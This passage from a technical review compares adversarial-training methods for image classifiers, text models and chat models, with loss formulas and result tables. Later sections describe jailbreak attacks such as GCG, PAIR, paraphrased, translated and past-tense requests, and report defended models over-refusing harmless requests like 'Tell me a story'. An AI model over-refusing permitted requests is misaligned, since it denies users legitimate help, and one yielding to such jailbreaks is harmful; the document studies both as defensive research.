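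The clean learner cannot be the only cause of Generalist's gain in clean accuracy. With ResNet-18, Generalist scored 4.8 points higher than adversarial-only training when one learner trained on clean images, and 2.6 points higher when both trained on adversarial images. Averaging weights over many steps is known to improve clean and robust accuracy by itself, and the main comparison does not separate that effect from the exchange between learners.

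The joint network also scores far higher under AutoAttack (40.06%) than the jointly trained ResNet-18 with shared normalisation that Zhang and colleagues tested at the same budget (7.03%). Their network's near-total loss of robustness must therefore depend on details of the training.

### When a clean teacher helps

Clean teachers have produced mixed results. LBGAT depends on one, but three methods that distil large robust networks into smaller ones (ARD, IAD and RSLAD) did poorly when a clean network replaced the robust teacher. Zhou and Pei attribute the difference to the features that adversarial training fails to learn and the size of the network that has to learn them.

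The analysis starts from a model in which every class has two features. Of the pictures in a class, 60% show both features, 20% show only the first and 20% show only the second. A network learns one of the features before the other. In clean training, learning the other feature always helps, because the network can then classify the pictures that show only that feature. In adversarial training, the attacker can also exploit the newly learned feature.

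Their numerical example gives the following probabilities for the correct class under attack, after correcting one exponent in the published calculation:

| Picture shows | Share of pictures | Network knows the first feature | Network has just learned the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 20% | 52% | 52% |
| Second feature only | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Both features | 60% | 52% | 21% |
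| Average | | 42% | 27% |

Learning the second feature lowers the average from 42% to 27%, so adversarial training does not initially favor learning it. If further training made the second feature as hard to exploit as the first, the average would rise to 54%. The network would do better with both features, but its average would have to fall first. Zhou and Pei chose these numbers by hand, so the example shows only that such a barrier is possible.

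A clean network has probably learned both features, and Zhou and Pei argue that its predictions can guide the robust network past the barrier. This argument is less convincing, because the ordinary label already gives the right class for a picture with only the second feature, and they do not show what the clean network's prediction adds.

They also suggest that a small network finds these predictions too difficult to reproduce. To test this, they trained five methods with a clean teacher on CIFAR-10, including LTD, which softens the teacher's predictions:

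| Method | Clean, WRN-34-10 | PGD, WRN-34-10 | Clean, ResNet-18 | PGD, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial-only, no teacher | 86.84% | 56.83% | 83.92% | 51.71% |
| ARD | 88.84% | 58.22% | 80.11% | 48.60% |
| IAD | 87.65% | 60.65% | 79.82% | 49.71% |
| RSLAD | 87.91% | 60.46% | 86.93% | 46.00% |
| LTD | 84.42% | 58.80% | 80.85% | 50.80% |
| LBGAT | 88.70% | 59.64% | 77.85% | 45.80% |

Robust accuracy rose for all five methods on the large network and fell for all five on the small one. Clean accuracy followed the same pattern, except that LTD lost clean accuracy on the large network and RSLAD gained it on the small one.

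Size can't be the whole explanation, because ACT improved robustness with a clean ResNet-18 teaching a robust ResNet-18. The LBGAT result is also doubtful. Waseda and colleagues found that LBGAT performed about as well as their modified TRADES, which reached 85.62% clean accuracy with ResNet-18. That is almost 8 points above the figure in the table. In another comparison in Zhou and Pei's paper, LBGAT reached 78.93% clean accuracy and 49.57% under PGD.

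Their remedy, CKTAT, makes the task easier in two ways. The robust network starts from the clean network's weights, and a temperature of 5 evens out the clean network's probabilities before they are used as targets. Without the temperature, clean accuracy fell from 83.45% to 81.64% and PGD accuracy fell by 3.4 points. Without the clean starting weights, both fell by about 1 point. These results fit the idea that easier targets help, but softer targets can also improve a network by discouraging overconfidence.

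CKTAT normally includes a consistency term like the one in TRADES. When Zhou and Pei removed it, the ResNet-18 reached 86.54% clean accuracy and 50.01% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.92% and 43.77% for adversarial-only training. A fixed clean teacher can therefore help even a small network on both measures.

### One-way and two-way teaching compared

Cui and colleagues compared a fixed clean teacher (BGAT) with one that keeps learning (LBGAT), on two datasets and with three versions of the loss. In all six comparisons, the fixed teacher gave higher clean accuracy, by 0.8 to 1.9 points, and the learning teacher gave higher PGD accuracy, by 0.8 to 4.3 points. But the fixed teacher was an ensemble of two large networks and the learning one was a single ResNet-18, so the difference in clean accuracy could come from the stronger teacher rather than from keeping it fixed.

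In the MAT paper, Liu and colleagues ran a closer test, training ResNet-18 students with clean or robust teachers that were either fixed or still learning. Clean teachers led to high clean accuracy, and robust teachers to high robust accuracy. Among robust teachers, the one that kept learning produced the more robust student. The paper draws no conclusion about whether a fixed or a learning clean teacher was better for clean accuracy, and the amount of computation was neither matched nor reported.

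None of these papers compares one-way with two-way teaching while holding the data, the size of both networks and the computation equal. A simple version of this test would be to set α to zero in ACT's loss function for the clean network, but not in the one for the robust network. The clean network would then stop learning from the robust one, and the rest of the training would be almost unchanged. Arani and colleagues used the same α in both loss functions, so their results cannot show whether the robust network gained anything from the clean network's drop in accuracy of up to 5 points.

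## Adversarial training that raises clean accuracy

In ACT, the clean network lost accuracy while it taught the robust one. Other methods use adversarial images to make a network more accurate on clean images than ordinary training does, so learning from both kinds of input does not always lower clean accuracy.

### AdvProp

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) first trained EfficientNets, a family of image classifiers numbered by size from B0 upwards, on adversarial ImageNet pictures and then on clean ones. With adversarial training alone, B3 had a clean accuracy of 78.2%, compared with 81.7% for ordinary training. Finishing on clean pictures raised it to 81.5%. The much larger B7 reached 84.8% when trained on adversarial and then clean pictures, 0.3 points better than with ordinary training. Xie and colleagues suspected that the clean phase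 partly overwrote what the network had learned from the adversarial pictures, so they designed AdvProp to train on both at once.

For each batch, AdvProp works as follows:

1. It runs PGD against the network with the pictures passing through an auxiliary set of batch normalisation layers.
2. It sends the clean pictures through the main normalisation layers and the adversarial ones through the auxiliary layers. The two kinds share all other layers.
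3. It adds the two losses with equal weight and updates the network.

After training, the developer discards the auxiliary layers and runs every test image through the main layers. The perturbation budgets are small, from 1/255 to 4/255.

The table compares AdvProp with ordinary training and with joint training on shared normalisation layers. Some entries are calculated from differences that Xie and colleagues report.

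| Network | Ordinary training | Joint, shared layers, 4/255 | AdvProp, 4/255 | AdvProp, best budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% | 76.2% | 77.1% | 77.6% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.7% | about 81.3% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 84.2% | 84.5% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% | 85.2% |

The gains for the small networks are doubtful. Xie and colleagues chose the best budget for each network using the same test images on which they report accuracy, and a gain of 0.2 points is about the sampling error for a test set of this size. At a fixed budget of 4/255, B0 did slightly worse than with ordinary training. The gains of 0.6 to 0.7 points for B5, B6 and B7 do not depend on choosing the best budget for each network.

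Joint training on clean and adversarial images, weighted equally and with all parameters shared, produced 0.6 points of B7's 0.7-point gain in clean accuracy. Mutual learning therefore does not always lower clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier ImageNet experiments to using stronger networks and smaller perturbations, with a limit of 4/255 instead of 16/255.

With shared layers, clean accuracy fell by 3.2 points for ResNet-50 and by 1.4 points for the much deeper ResNet-200, so size alone does not produce the gain. AdvProp, which uses separate layers, raised clean accuracy by 0.4 and 0.8 points respectively. Separate layers turned a loss into a gain in every ResNet that the team tried.

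Xie and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain to the separate statistics. To support this, they ran clean images through the auxiliary layers, which lowered accuracy by 3.4 points for B0 and 1.9 points for B7. They conclude from the smaller drop for B7 that larger networks represent clean and adversarial images more similarly. But the auxiliary layers also have different affine parameters, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the statistics. Xie and Yuille's plot has the same flaw.

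AdvProp helped more on difficult pictures. On ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs that networks often misclassify, it raised B7's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7%, while joint training with shared layers reached 40.4%. Xie and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack for any of these networks.

### Two classification tokens

In *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) asked how few separate parameters would be enough. They treated AdvProp's separate normalisation layers as one example of an adapter and looked for smaller adapters.

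The main network was ViT-B16, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. It cuts a picture into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of 768 numbers. It adds a classification token, which starts with the same learned values for every picture. The tokens exchange information in each layer. In this version, the final classifier uses the average of the picture tokens, so the classification token affects the answer only through its influence on them.

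Rebuffi and colleagues gave the network two classification tokens, one for clean images and one for adversarial images, which added only 768 parameters. They trained on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD. "Clean mode" means the network uses its clean parameters at test time.

| Training | Clean mode, clean accuracy | Clean mode, robust accuracy | Robust mode, clean accuracy | Robust mode, robust accuracy |
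|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.64% | 0% | – | – |
| Adversarial-only | – | – | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Two sets of normalisation parameters | 83.63% | 0% | 77.65% | 50.02% |
| Two classification tokens | 83.56% | 0.01% | 77.69% | 49.87% |

Joint training with all parameters shared gave 82.37% clean accuracy and no robustness. For this network, using separate parameters therefore changed a small loss in clean accuracy into a gain of almost 1 point. Two classification tokens did about as well as two complete sets of normalisation parameters, which need 49 times as many extra parameters.

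These results used equal weights on the two losses. With a weight of 0.4 on the clean loss and 0.6 on the adversarial one, clean accuracy in clean mode rose to 83.76%, 1.12 points above ordinary training, and accuracy under PGD in robust mode also rose, to 52.19%. Giving the clean loss less weight improved clean accuracy here, but usually reduced it in networks without separate parameters.

The attack used in training also had to be strong enough. When Rebuffi and colleagues replaced their two-step attack with either of two one-step attacks, clean accuracy fell to about 81%, lower than with ordinary training, and the robust mode had no robustness. They suspect that the network learned to defeat the one-step attack without becoming robust, and then learned nothing more of use from the adversarial images.

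### Separate statistics are unnecessary

ViT-B16 uses layer normalisation, which never mixes statistics across images, so separate batch statistics cannot explain its gain. Rebuffi and colleagues also tested the role of separate statistics on a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, where clean and adversarial images shared statistics but had their own scales and shifts. Clean accuracy in clean mode and robust accuracy in robust mode both matched those of AdvProp's design.

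With shared parameters, the ResNet-50 had almost no robustness by the end of training, whether it used batch, layer or group normalisation. Xie and Yuille, by contrast, had found that group normalisation preserved robustness. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Xie and Yuille's randomly targeted attack, which is easier to resist than their own.

### Mixing the two tokens

A user of this network still has to choose between the clean and robust modes. Rebuffi and colleagues offer settings in between by mixing the tokens:

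token = β · clean token + (1 − β) · adversarial token

The network is in clean mode at β = 1 and in robust mode at β = 0. Lowering β from 1 to 0 gradually reduces clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy, with no retraining. Mixing the tokens works because the two modes share the rest of the network. When the weights of two separately trained networks, one ordinary and one robust, were mixed instead, both clean and robust accuracy collapsed. Averaging the predictions of the two modes gave a slightly better balance than mixing the tokens, but it requires running the network twice.

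A mixed token also helped on unusual pictures. The team averaged accuracy over ImageNet and seven variants of it, including sketches and corrupted photographs. With β = 0.9, the average was 61.23%, compared with 55.84% for ordinary training and 56.09% for adversarial-only training. The team chose β using this same average, so 61.23% may be slightly too high. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 83.69%, almost the same as in clean mode.

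The gain in clean accuracy also appeared on smaller datasets. At a budget of 2/255, two-token training beat ordinary training on all seven datasets that Rebuffi and colleagues tried, with gains from 0.2 points on MNIST to 2.4 points on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, it did worse than ordinary training on two of them, by 1.7 points on SVHN and 2.0 points on DMLab.

### AdvAmd

AdvAmd is the remedy that Yu and colleagues propose for the loss they blame on mutual learning. It begins with a trained network and has three components:

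- **Weakened perturbations.** If an attack changes a picture x to x + δ, AdvAmd also trains on x + φδ, where φ is 0.7 for FGSM, 0.5 for PGD and 0.6 for DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- **An auxiliary normalisation layer.** Adversarial pictures go through it, while clean and weakened pictures go through the original layer.
- **Class weights.** The loss on adversarial pictures gives more weight to classes that are easy to attack.

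For class k, the weight is

A_k = 1 − (sum of attack difficulties into and out of class k) / (2(N − 1))

where N is the number of classes and each difficulty lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that there are three classes, and that the difficulty is 0.2 for changing "cat" to "dog", 0.8 for "cat" to "truck", 0.4 for "dog" to "cat" and 0.6 for "truck" to "cat". The sum is 2.0, so the weight for "cat" is 1 − 2.0/4 = 0.5. If all four difficulties were 0.9, the weight would be 0.1. Yu and colleagues give no formula for the difficulties themselves.

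They tested the components separately on DeiT-base, a vision transformer, using ImageNet. The figures below are percentage-point changes from the original network's clean accuracy.

| Components | Clean, trained with FGSM, ε = 0.01 | Clean, trained with PGD, ε = 0.1 | Under that PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened perturbations only | −1.3 | −3.6 | −9.2 |
| Auxiliary layer only | +0.4 | +0.1 | −8.7 |
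| Class weights only | +0.5 | +0.1 | −8.5 |
| Weakened perturbations and auxiliary layer | +1.4 | +0.6 | −5.3 |
| Weakened perturbations and class weights | +1.5 | +0.7 | −5.2 |
| Auxiliary layer and class weights | +2.3 | +1.2 | −4.8 |
| All three | +2.5 | +1.5 | −4.6 |

The auxiliary layer and the class weights account for most of the gain. Weakened perturbations lowered clean accuracy when used alone but raised it by one point when combined with either of the other two. Yu and colleagues do not explain this reversal.

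The class weights may help for a simpler reason than the one given in the paper. No weight can exceed 1, so the formula also reduces the total influence of the adversarial loss. If the weights averaged 0.5, the clean loss would have twice the influence of the adversarial loss, and in networks with shared parameters, more weight on the clean loss usually raises clean accuracy. Giving every class the same reduced weight would show whether attack difficulty matters. Because AdvAmd continues from a network that has already finished training, it would also be useful to train that original network for the same additional time on clean images alone.

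It is also unclear what kind of auxiliary layer Yu and colleagues added to DeiT. They describe adding a batch normalisation layer beside each original one, but vision transformers such as DeiT normally use layer normalisation instead. If they added a second set of layer normalisation parameters, the method resembles the adapters of Rebuffi and colleagues, and separate batch statistics cannot explain why it works. If they inserted new batch normalisation layers, they changed the architecture, and the comparison with the original DeiT would need to control for that change.

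### AdvAmd under attack

Yu and colleagues claim that AdvAmd improves clean accuracy without weakening the defence. They always use the original normalisation layers at test time, reasoning that the network has no information about whether an image is adversarial. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the corresponding clean branch had 0.10% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the clean mode of ViT-B16 was just as vulnerable.

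AdvAmd's clean branch could be more robust than these because it also trains on the weakened adversarial pictures. In the version with only the auxiliary layer, the original layers train only on clean pictures, as in AdvProp, so this version should have almost no robustness. Yet with the YOLO-V5 detector, it lost 7.7 points under PGD at ε = 0.1, about the same as with ordinary adversarial training. This adds to the doubts about whether the attack was strong enough and aimed at the right network.

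The results for DeiT support the same conclusion. With all three components, accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1 was only 6.1 points below the same network's clean accuracy. For Rebuffi and colleagues' adversarial-only ViT-B16, the gap was 20.7 points at ε = 4/255, which is less than a sixth of 0.1 if both teams used pixel values from 0 to 1. The AdvAmd experiments used only FGSM, DeepFool and PGD, which all rely on gradients. Until someone attacks the finished networks directly with AutoAttack, the claim about robustness has little support.

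### Perturbed word embeddings

In language tasks, several teams have raised clean scores without separate parameters. An attacker cannot change a word slightly, as they can a pixel. But a language network first converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training can perturb those numbers.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, do this while fine-tuning a pretrained network:

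1. Add a small random perturbation to the embeddings.
2. Compute the loss and its gradients with respect to both the weights and the embeddings.
3. Store the weight gradient, and move the perturbation in the direction that raises the loss, keeping it within the budget.
4. After K repetitions of the previous two steps, update the weights once with the average of the stored gradients.

Ordinary PGD training computes similar gradients at every step but uses only the last one to update the weights. FreeLB uses all of them, so the network learns from perturbations that range from weak to strong.

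FreeLB raised the overall test score of BERT-base on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. It raised the score of an ensemble of seven RoBERTa-large networks per task from 88.5 to 88.8. Zhu and colleagues also ran single RoBERTa-large networks five times each on the development data. The median score rose from 67.6 to 71.1 on CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, which has 8,500 training sentences. On MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples, the median was 90.6, compared with a published 90.2 for ordinary fine-tuning.

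The larger gain on the smaller task would fit the idea that adversarial training acts as a regulariser. But part of the CoLA gain came from using the same dropout mask (the random set of units switched off during fine-tuning) through all K steps of FreeLB. Without that change, the CoLA score was 69.3. On the GLUE test data, the RoBERTa ensemble's CoLA score rose by only 0.2 points, and BERT-base did slightly worse with FreeLB on MRPC, a paraphrase task.

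*SMART* (2019) describes a related method that penalises changes in the output when the embeddings change slightly. The method improved on ordinary fine-tuning in all eight GLUE tasks tested. On MNLI, BERT-base's accuracy rose by 1.1 points on the kinds of text it was trained on and 1.6 points on other kinds.

FreeLB also made the network less sensitive to perturbed embeddings. Under a 2,000-step attack, the median increase in loss on CoLA was 0.00014, compared with 0.00061 after ordinary fine-tuning. Both increases are tiny because Zhu and colleagues limited the perturbations to sizes at which a reference network still answered correctly. The measurement does not show whether either network would resist an attacker who replaces whole words, since a synonym's embedding may lie far outside that limit.

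Later researchers have questioned whether the perturbations are worth the extra computation. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) note that repeated attacks greatly increase the computation needed for training. They instead remove the direction in which a sentence's token representations vary most, and report better robustness with similar clean accuracy. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition entry for separating the logic of an argument from its content. A version with FreeLB scored 57.53, the same as one with a consistency loss that needs less computation, and the team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger network.

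### Bird recordings

In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025), Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues improved both clean performance and robustness. They trained two kinds of network on recordings of individual birds and tested them on recordings from unattended microphones, which often pick up several species calling at once. They combined TRADES with AWP's weight perturbations, so one set of parameters handled both clean and perturbed sounds.

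Average precision on clean test recordings rose by up to 10.5% relative to ordinary training, so a score of 30 would become about 33. One network also kept more of its performance under attack, with its robustness score rising from 0.74 to 0.89 at ε = 0.01.

The test recordings differed greatly from the training recordings, so the networks were tested on unfamiliar conditions even without an attack. Learning to ignore small changes may help more in that situation than on CIFAR-10, where training and test images come from the same collection. AdvProp's larger gains on difficult images are consistent with this explanation.

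### Conditions for a gain

The cases differ in their use of separate parameters and in how much robustness remains:

| Case | Change in clean score | Separate parameters | Robustness of the version that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvProp, EfficientNet-B7 | +0.7 | Yes | Not reported |
| Joint training, EfficientNet-B7 | +0.6 | No | Not reported |
| Two tokens, ViT-B16 | +1.1 | Yes | About 0% with equal weights |
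| AdvAmd, DeiT-base | +2.5 | Yes, type unclear | Tested only with weak or unclear attacks |
| FreeLB, RoBERTa-large ensemble | +0.3 | No | Higher for single networks, tested only on embeddings |

Separate parameters helped most where joint training without them would have lowered clean accuracy, as in the ResNets and the smallest EfficientNet. They are not essential for vision transformers. Rebuffi and colleagues report 83.14% clean accuracy for a fully shared ViT-B16 trained with another team's method, Pyramid-AT, half a percentage point above their ordinarily trained network.

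Small budgets also help, but the best budget depends on the network. EfficientNet-B0 did best at 1/255. When the budget rose from 4/255 to 6/255, B7's accuracy rose slightly to 85.3% with separate layers and fell slightly to 85.0% with shared layers.

Adversarial images improve accuracy beyond what ordinary data augmentation achieves. Xie and colleagues compared AdvProp with AutoAugment, which alters training images in ways such as rotating and shearing them. For EfficientNet-B7, AutoAugment alone raised accuracy by 0.5 points over basic preprocessing, AdvProp alone by 0.9, and the two together by 1.2.

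For ViT-B16, however, the gain in clean accuracy disappeared when the network switched to its robust token. With this token and equal weights on the two losses, its clean accuracy was 77.69%, almost 1 point higher than with adversarial-only training but 5 points lower than with ordinary training.

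## Language models trained on attacks and ordinary requests

Developers of chat models also train on attacks and ordinary requests together, and this defence can make the model worse at ordinary tasks. In a jailbreak, an attacker starts with a harmful request that the model would normally refuse and changes the prompt until the model complies. Researchers usually measure robustness by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack works, so a lower rate means a more robust model.

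Training a language model on attacks may make it write worse answers to ordinary requests or refuse harmless ones, a problem called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a programming question that is worded like a violent one.

### The joint objective

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues introduced a defence called R2D2 in *HarmBench* (2024), which is mainly a benchmark of attacks. R2D2 adds three losses with equal weight:

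toward loss = −log p( refusal | attacked harmful request )

away loss = −log( 1 − p( harmful answer | attacked harmful request ) )

utility loss = −log p( good answer | ordinary request )

The toward loss makes a fixed refusal more likely, and the away loss makes the harmful answer less likely. The utility loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations, and it serves as the clean term in joint training.

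Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, changed the away loss to log p(harmful answer). With R2D2's version, they could not find a model that was both robust and useful, possibly because that loss weakens too early. When the harmful answer has a probability of 0.01, the slope is about 1 for R2D2's loss and 100 for the new one. The new loss has no lower limit, so they added cut-offs to stop training from driving it too far.

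### Weakening or removing the utility loss

A model that refuses every request has very low toward and away losses. Xhonneux and colleagues report that Mazeika's team needed the utility loss to keep its model from refusing everything.

A simplified case shows how its weight matters. Suppose that a model can't tell a certain harmless request from a harmful one, and that it refuses both with probability r and complies otherwise. The toward and away losses are then both −log r. If the utility loss has weight w, the total is

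−2 · log r − w · log(1 − r)

which is lowest at r = 2/(2 + w). The model refuses the harmless request 67% of the time at w = 1, 80% at w = 0.5, and always at w = 0. A model that can tell the two requests apart doesn't face this compromise, so over-refusal also depends on which differences training teaches it to notice.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that models often learn to refuse in response to harmless cues as well as harmful ones, because harmful training requests contain both. This fits an earlier observation by Xhonneux and colleagues that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story", apparently because the harmful requests in its training data were also commands. The model answered when the request began with "Could you please", but it also answered a harmful request phrased that way. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language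 Models* (2026) treats the spread of refusal to harmless requests as a coupling between gradients and tests a projection that keeps updates away from refusal directions.

Some methods protect ordinary behaviour without a utility loss. CAPO, also from Xhonneux and colleagues, uses no ordinary conversations and instead compares the model with its original version. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the refusal, minus the same amount for the harmful answer. The loss is

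( h − 1/(2β) )²

The target for h is 2 at β = 0.25 and 10 at β = 0.05, so a smaller β calls for a larger departure from the original model. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma, a small open model, with different values of β and different perturbation budgets. The results ranged from robust models that were no longer useful to models that were slightly more useful than the original but less robust. Phi-3-mini, another small model, resisted every attack in the main tests when trained with CAPO, and it answered more harmless requests than the version trained with a utility loss. Training therefore does not require utility data if another part of the loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

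### Why multiple-choice tests miss refusals

Developers often measure the loss of clean accuracy with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, or ARC, a set of science questions. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that the standard versions of both leave out the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Safety tests include it. A model can therefore refuse most requests in conversation and still score well. ARC scoring also compares the probabilities of the listed answers, so the model cannot refuse.

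In *MixAT* (2025), Dékány and colleagues measured both kinds of drawback for several defences on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. The Harmless set has 40 simple requests phrased like harmful ones, and XSTest has 250 harmless requests designed to reveal over-refusal. In the last column, a harmful request counts as broken if any attack succeeds.

| Training | MMLU | Harmless, answered | XSTest, answered | At least one attack succeeds |
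|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 56.2% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| R2D2 | 56.1% | 30.0% | 33.6% | 77.5% |
| CAT | 54.8% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 70.0% |
| LAT, fine-tuning on ordinary data | 22.9% | 45.0% | 38.4% | 52.5% |
| LAT, KL penalty on ordinary data | 55.4% | 95.0% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Paraphrased attacks only | 56.4% | 97.5% | 94.0% | 77.5% |
| MixAT | 55.8% | 97.5% | 74.0% | 15.0% |

R2D2 scored almost the same as the undefended model on MMLU but answered only 30% of the simple harmless requests. CAT answered nearly all of those but only half of the ones in XSTest, so the choice of harmless requests also affects the result.

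Qwen2.5-14B, a larger open model, showed a similar mismatch. MixAT raised its score on the easier ARC questions from 83.8% to 86.2%, but the share of XSTest requests it answered fell from 99.2% to 40.4%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell from 85.3 to 62.3 out of 100.

*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found the same problem with defences that change only the prompt. Two of them refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions, but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

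### What each method perturbs and protects

R2D2 perturbs the prompt's text with GCG, an automated search over tokens. Each search takes about 20 minutes on one processor, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts and updates a few at each training step. CAT, the method Xhonneux and colleagues used with the new away loss, perturbs the embeddings instead and needs at least 299 times less computation. Embedding perturbations had raised clean scores in text classifiers, but CAT usually lowers them in chat models.

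Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations inside the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed four layers toward a harmful answer and also perturbed the embeddings. They protected ordinary behaviour by either fine-tuning on conversations or adding a KL penalty, which keeps the model's output probabilities close to the original ones. The penalty generally worked better.

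Circuit breakers, from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, do not use attacks in training. Their loss compares the new model's activations with those of a frozen copy of the original:

c₁ · max( 0, cos( new(harmful), old(harmful) ) ) + c₂ · ‖ new(ordinary) − old(ordinary) ‖

The first term makes the model's activations on harmful text orthogonal to those of the original model, which disrupts the harmful answer. The second, the retain loss, keeps activations on ordinary text close to the original model's. Its weight, c₂, starts at zero and rises until the two terms are weighted equally. The retain loss resembles a consistency loss with a stop-gradient, but it compares the trained model with the original on the same input, while the image methods compare a single model's responses to two inputs.

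MixAT perturbs the embeddings of harmful requests, and in half of the batches it paraphrases the requests first.

The next table gives each method's published results. The CAT figures come from *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from the papers that introduced the methods. UltraChat is a collection of ordinary conversations.

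| Method | Model | Protection of ordinary behaviour | Clean cost | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Mistral 7B | Fine-tuning on UltraChat | MT-Bench 6.0, against 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model | GCG: 5.9%, against 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat |
| CAT | Zephyr-7B | Fine-tuning on UltraChat | MMLU 59.1% to 56.0% | Average: 85.6% to 5.0% |
| LAT with embedding attacks | Llama-3-8B | KL penalty on UltraChat | MMLU 63.8% to 61.3% | GCG: 19.7% to 0.9% |
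| Circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Retain loss on UltraChat, XSTest and refusals | MT-Bench 8.05 to 8.00; refusals of real user requests 2.2% to 6.2% | Average: 38.1% to 3.8% |
| MixAT | Zephyr-7B | Utility loss on ordinary instructions | XSTest answered: 98.8% to 74.0% | Any attack: 100% to 15% |

The losses in this table are probably too low for several methods. Zou and colleagues also gave R2D2 an MT-Bench score of 6.0 but gave Mistral's chat model 7.6, a gap that would triple R2D2's loss. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their Llama-3-8B model answered 99.8% of harmless requests on a test they built. But when Dékány and colleagues tested a published Llama-3-8B model trained with LAT, it answered 63.6% of XSTest, compared with 98.0% for the undefended model.

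XSTest isn't a fair test of over-refusal for circuit breakers, because Zou and colleagues included it in the training data. On OR-Bench, a different set of borderline requests, *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) reports sharply higher over-refusal for both circuit breakers and LAT.

The robustness figures are also uncertain. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few changes to an attack on the embeddings and broke circuit-breaker models on every request, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 9.6% and 15.7% for such attacks. The attack requires access to the model's internals, which an ordinary user of a chat service doesn't have.

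Two teams disagree on whether R2D2 or CAT better resists PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request. Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeds 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, while Dékány and colleagues report 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. Both teams used 40 harmful requests, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a reversal this large, but different chat templates or attack settings might.

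### Results from 2025 and 2026

Models trained with MixAT were much harder to break than those trained with earlier methods, but the trade-off remained. Zephyr-7B trained on paraphrases alone answered 94.0% of XSTest prompts, but at least one attack still succeeded on 77.5% of harmful requests. Adding embedding perturbations reduced this attack success rate to 15.0% and lowered XSTest compliance by 20 points. Adding GCG attacks as well reduced the rate to 7.5% and lowered compliance by another 18 points.

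Dékány and colleagues also found a way to adjust the balance after training. MixAT leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them, which a developer can multiply by a constant λ:

new weights = original weights + λ · learned addition

At λ = 0 the model is undefended. Values between 0.5 and 1 gave good robustness with little loss of usefulness, and above 1 the model began to refuse too often. Averaging the weights of image classifiers trained separately for clean and robust accuracy had destroyed both. Scaling by λ probably works better because both versions of the chat model started from the same weights.

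WARDEN, the method in Zhang and colleagues' paper, gives more weight to attacks that the model handles badly. It replaces the average adversarial loss with

τ · log( average of exp( loss / τ ) )

where τ controls how strongly the hardest attacks dominate. If two attacks have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88% of the weight at τ = 1 and 55% at τ = 10. The utility loss, where the original method has one, stays the same.

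Adding WARDEN's reweighting to CAT often reduced attack success with little loss of usefulness. On Zephyr-7B, one version lowered average attack success from 7.5% to 3.9%, and the model answered all 40 harmless requests, while the team's own CAT model answered 90%. On Llama-3-8B, the same version reduced attack success to zero but answered only 65% of the harmless requests. Reweighting may not be the main cause of this low rate, because Dékány and colleagues measured the same 65% for ordinary CAT on that model. A second version, which recalculates the strength of the reweighting at every step, lowered attack success from 6.25% to 4.5% and kept usefulness close to CAT's.

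Defended models can still comply when someone translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the narrow range of harmful requests in training. Their method, DAT, generates more varied requests and then perturbs their embeddings, as CAT does. Like Sheshadri and colleagues, they protect ordinary behaviour with a KL penalty, which gave a better balance than fine-tuning in their early experiments. That finding calls for some caution, because with LAT on Zephyr-7B, the version with the KL penalty answered far more harmless requests than the fine-tuned one but was also much easier to attack.

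### Where the comparison with images fails

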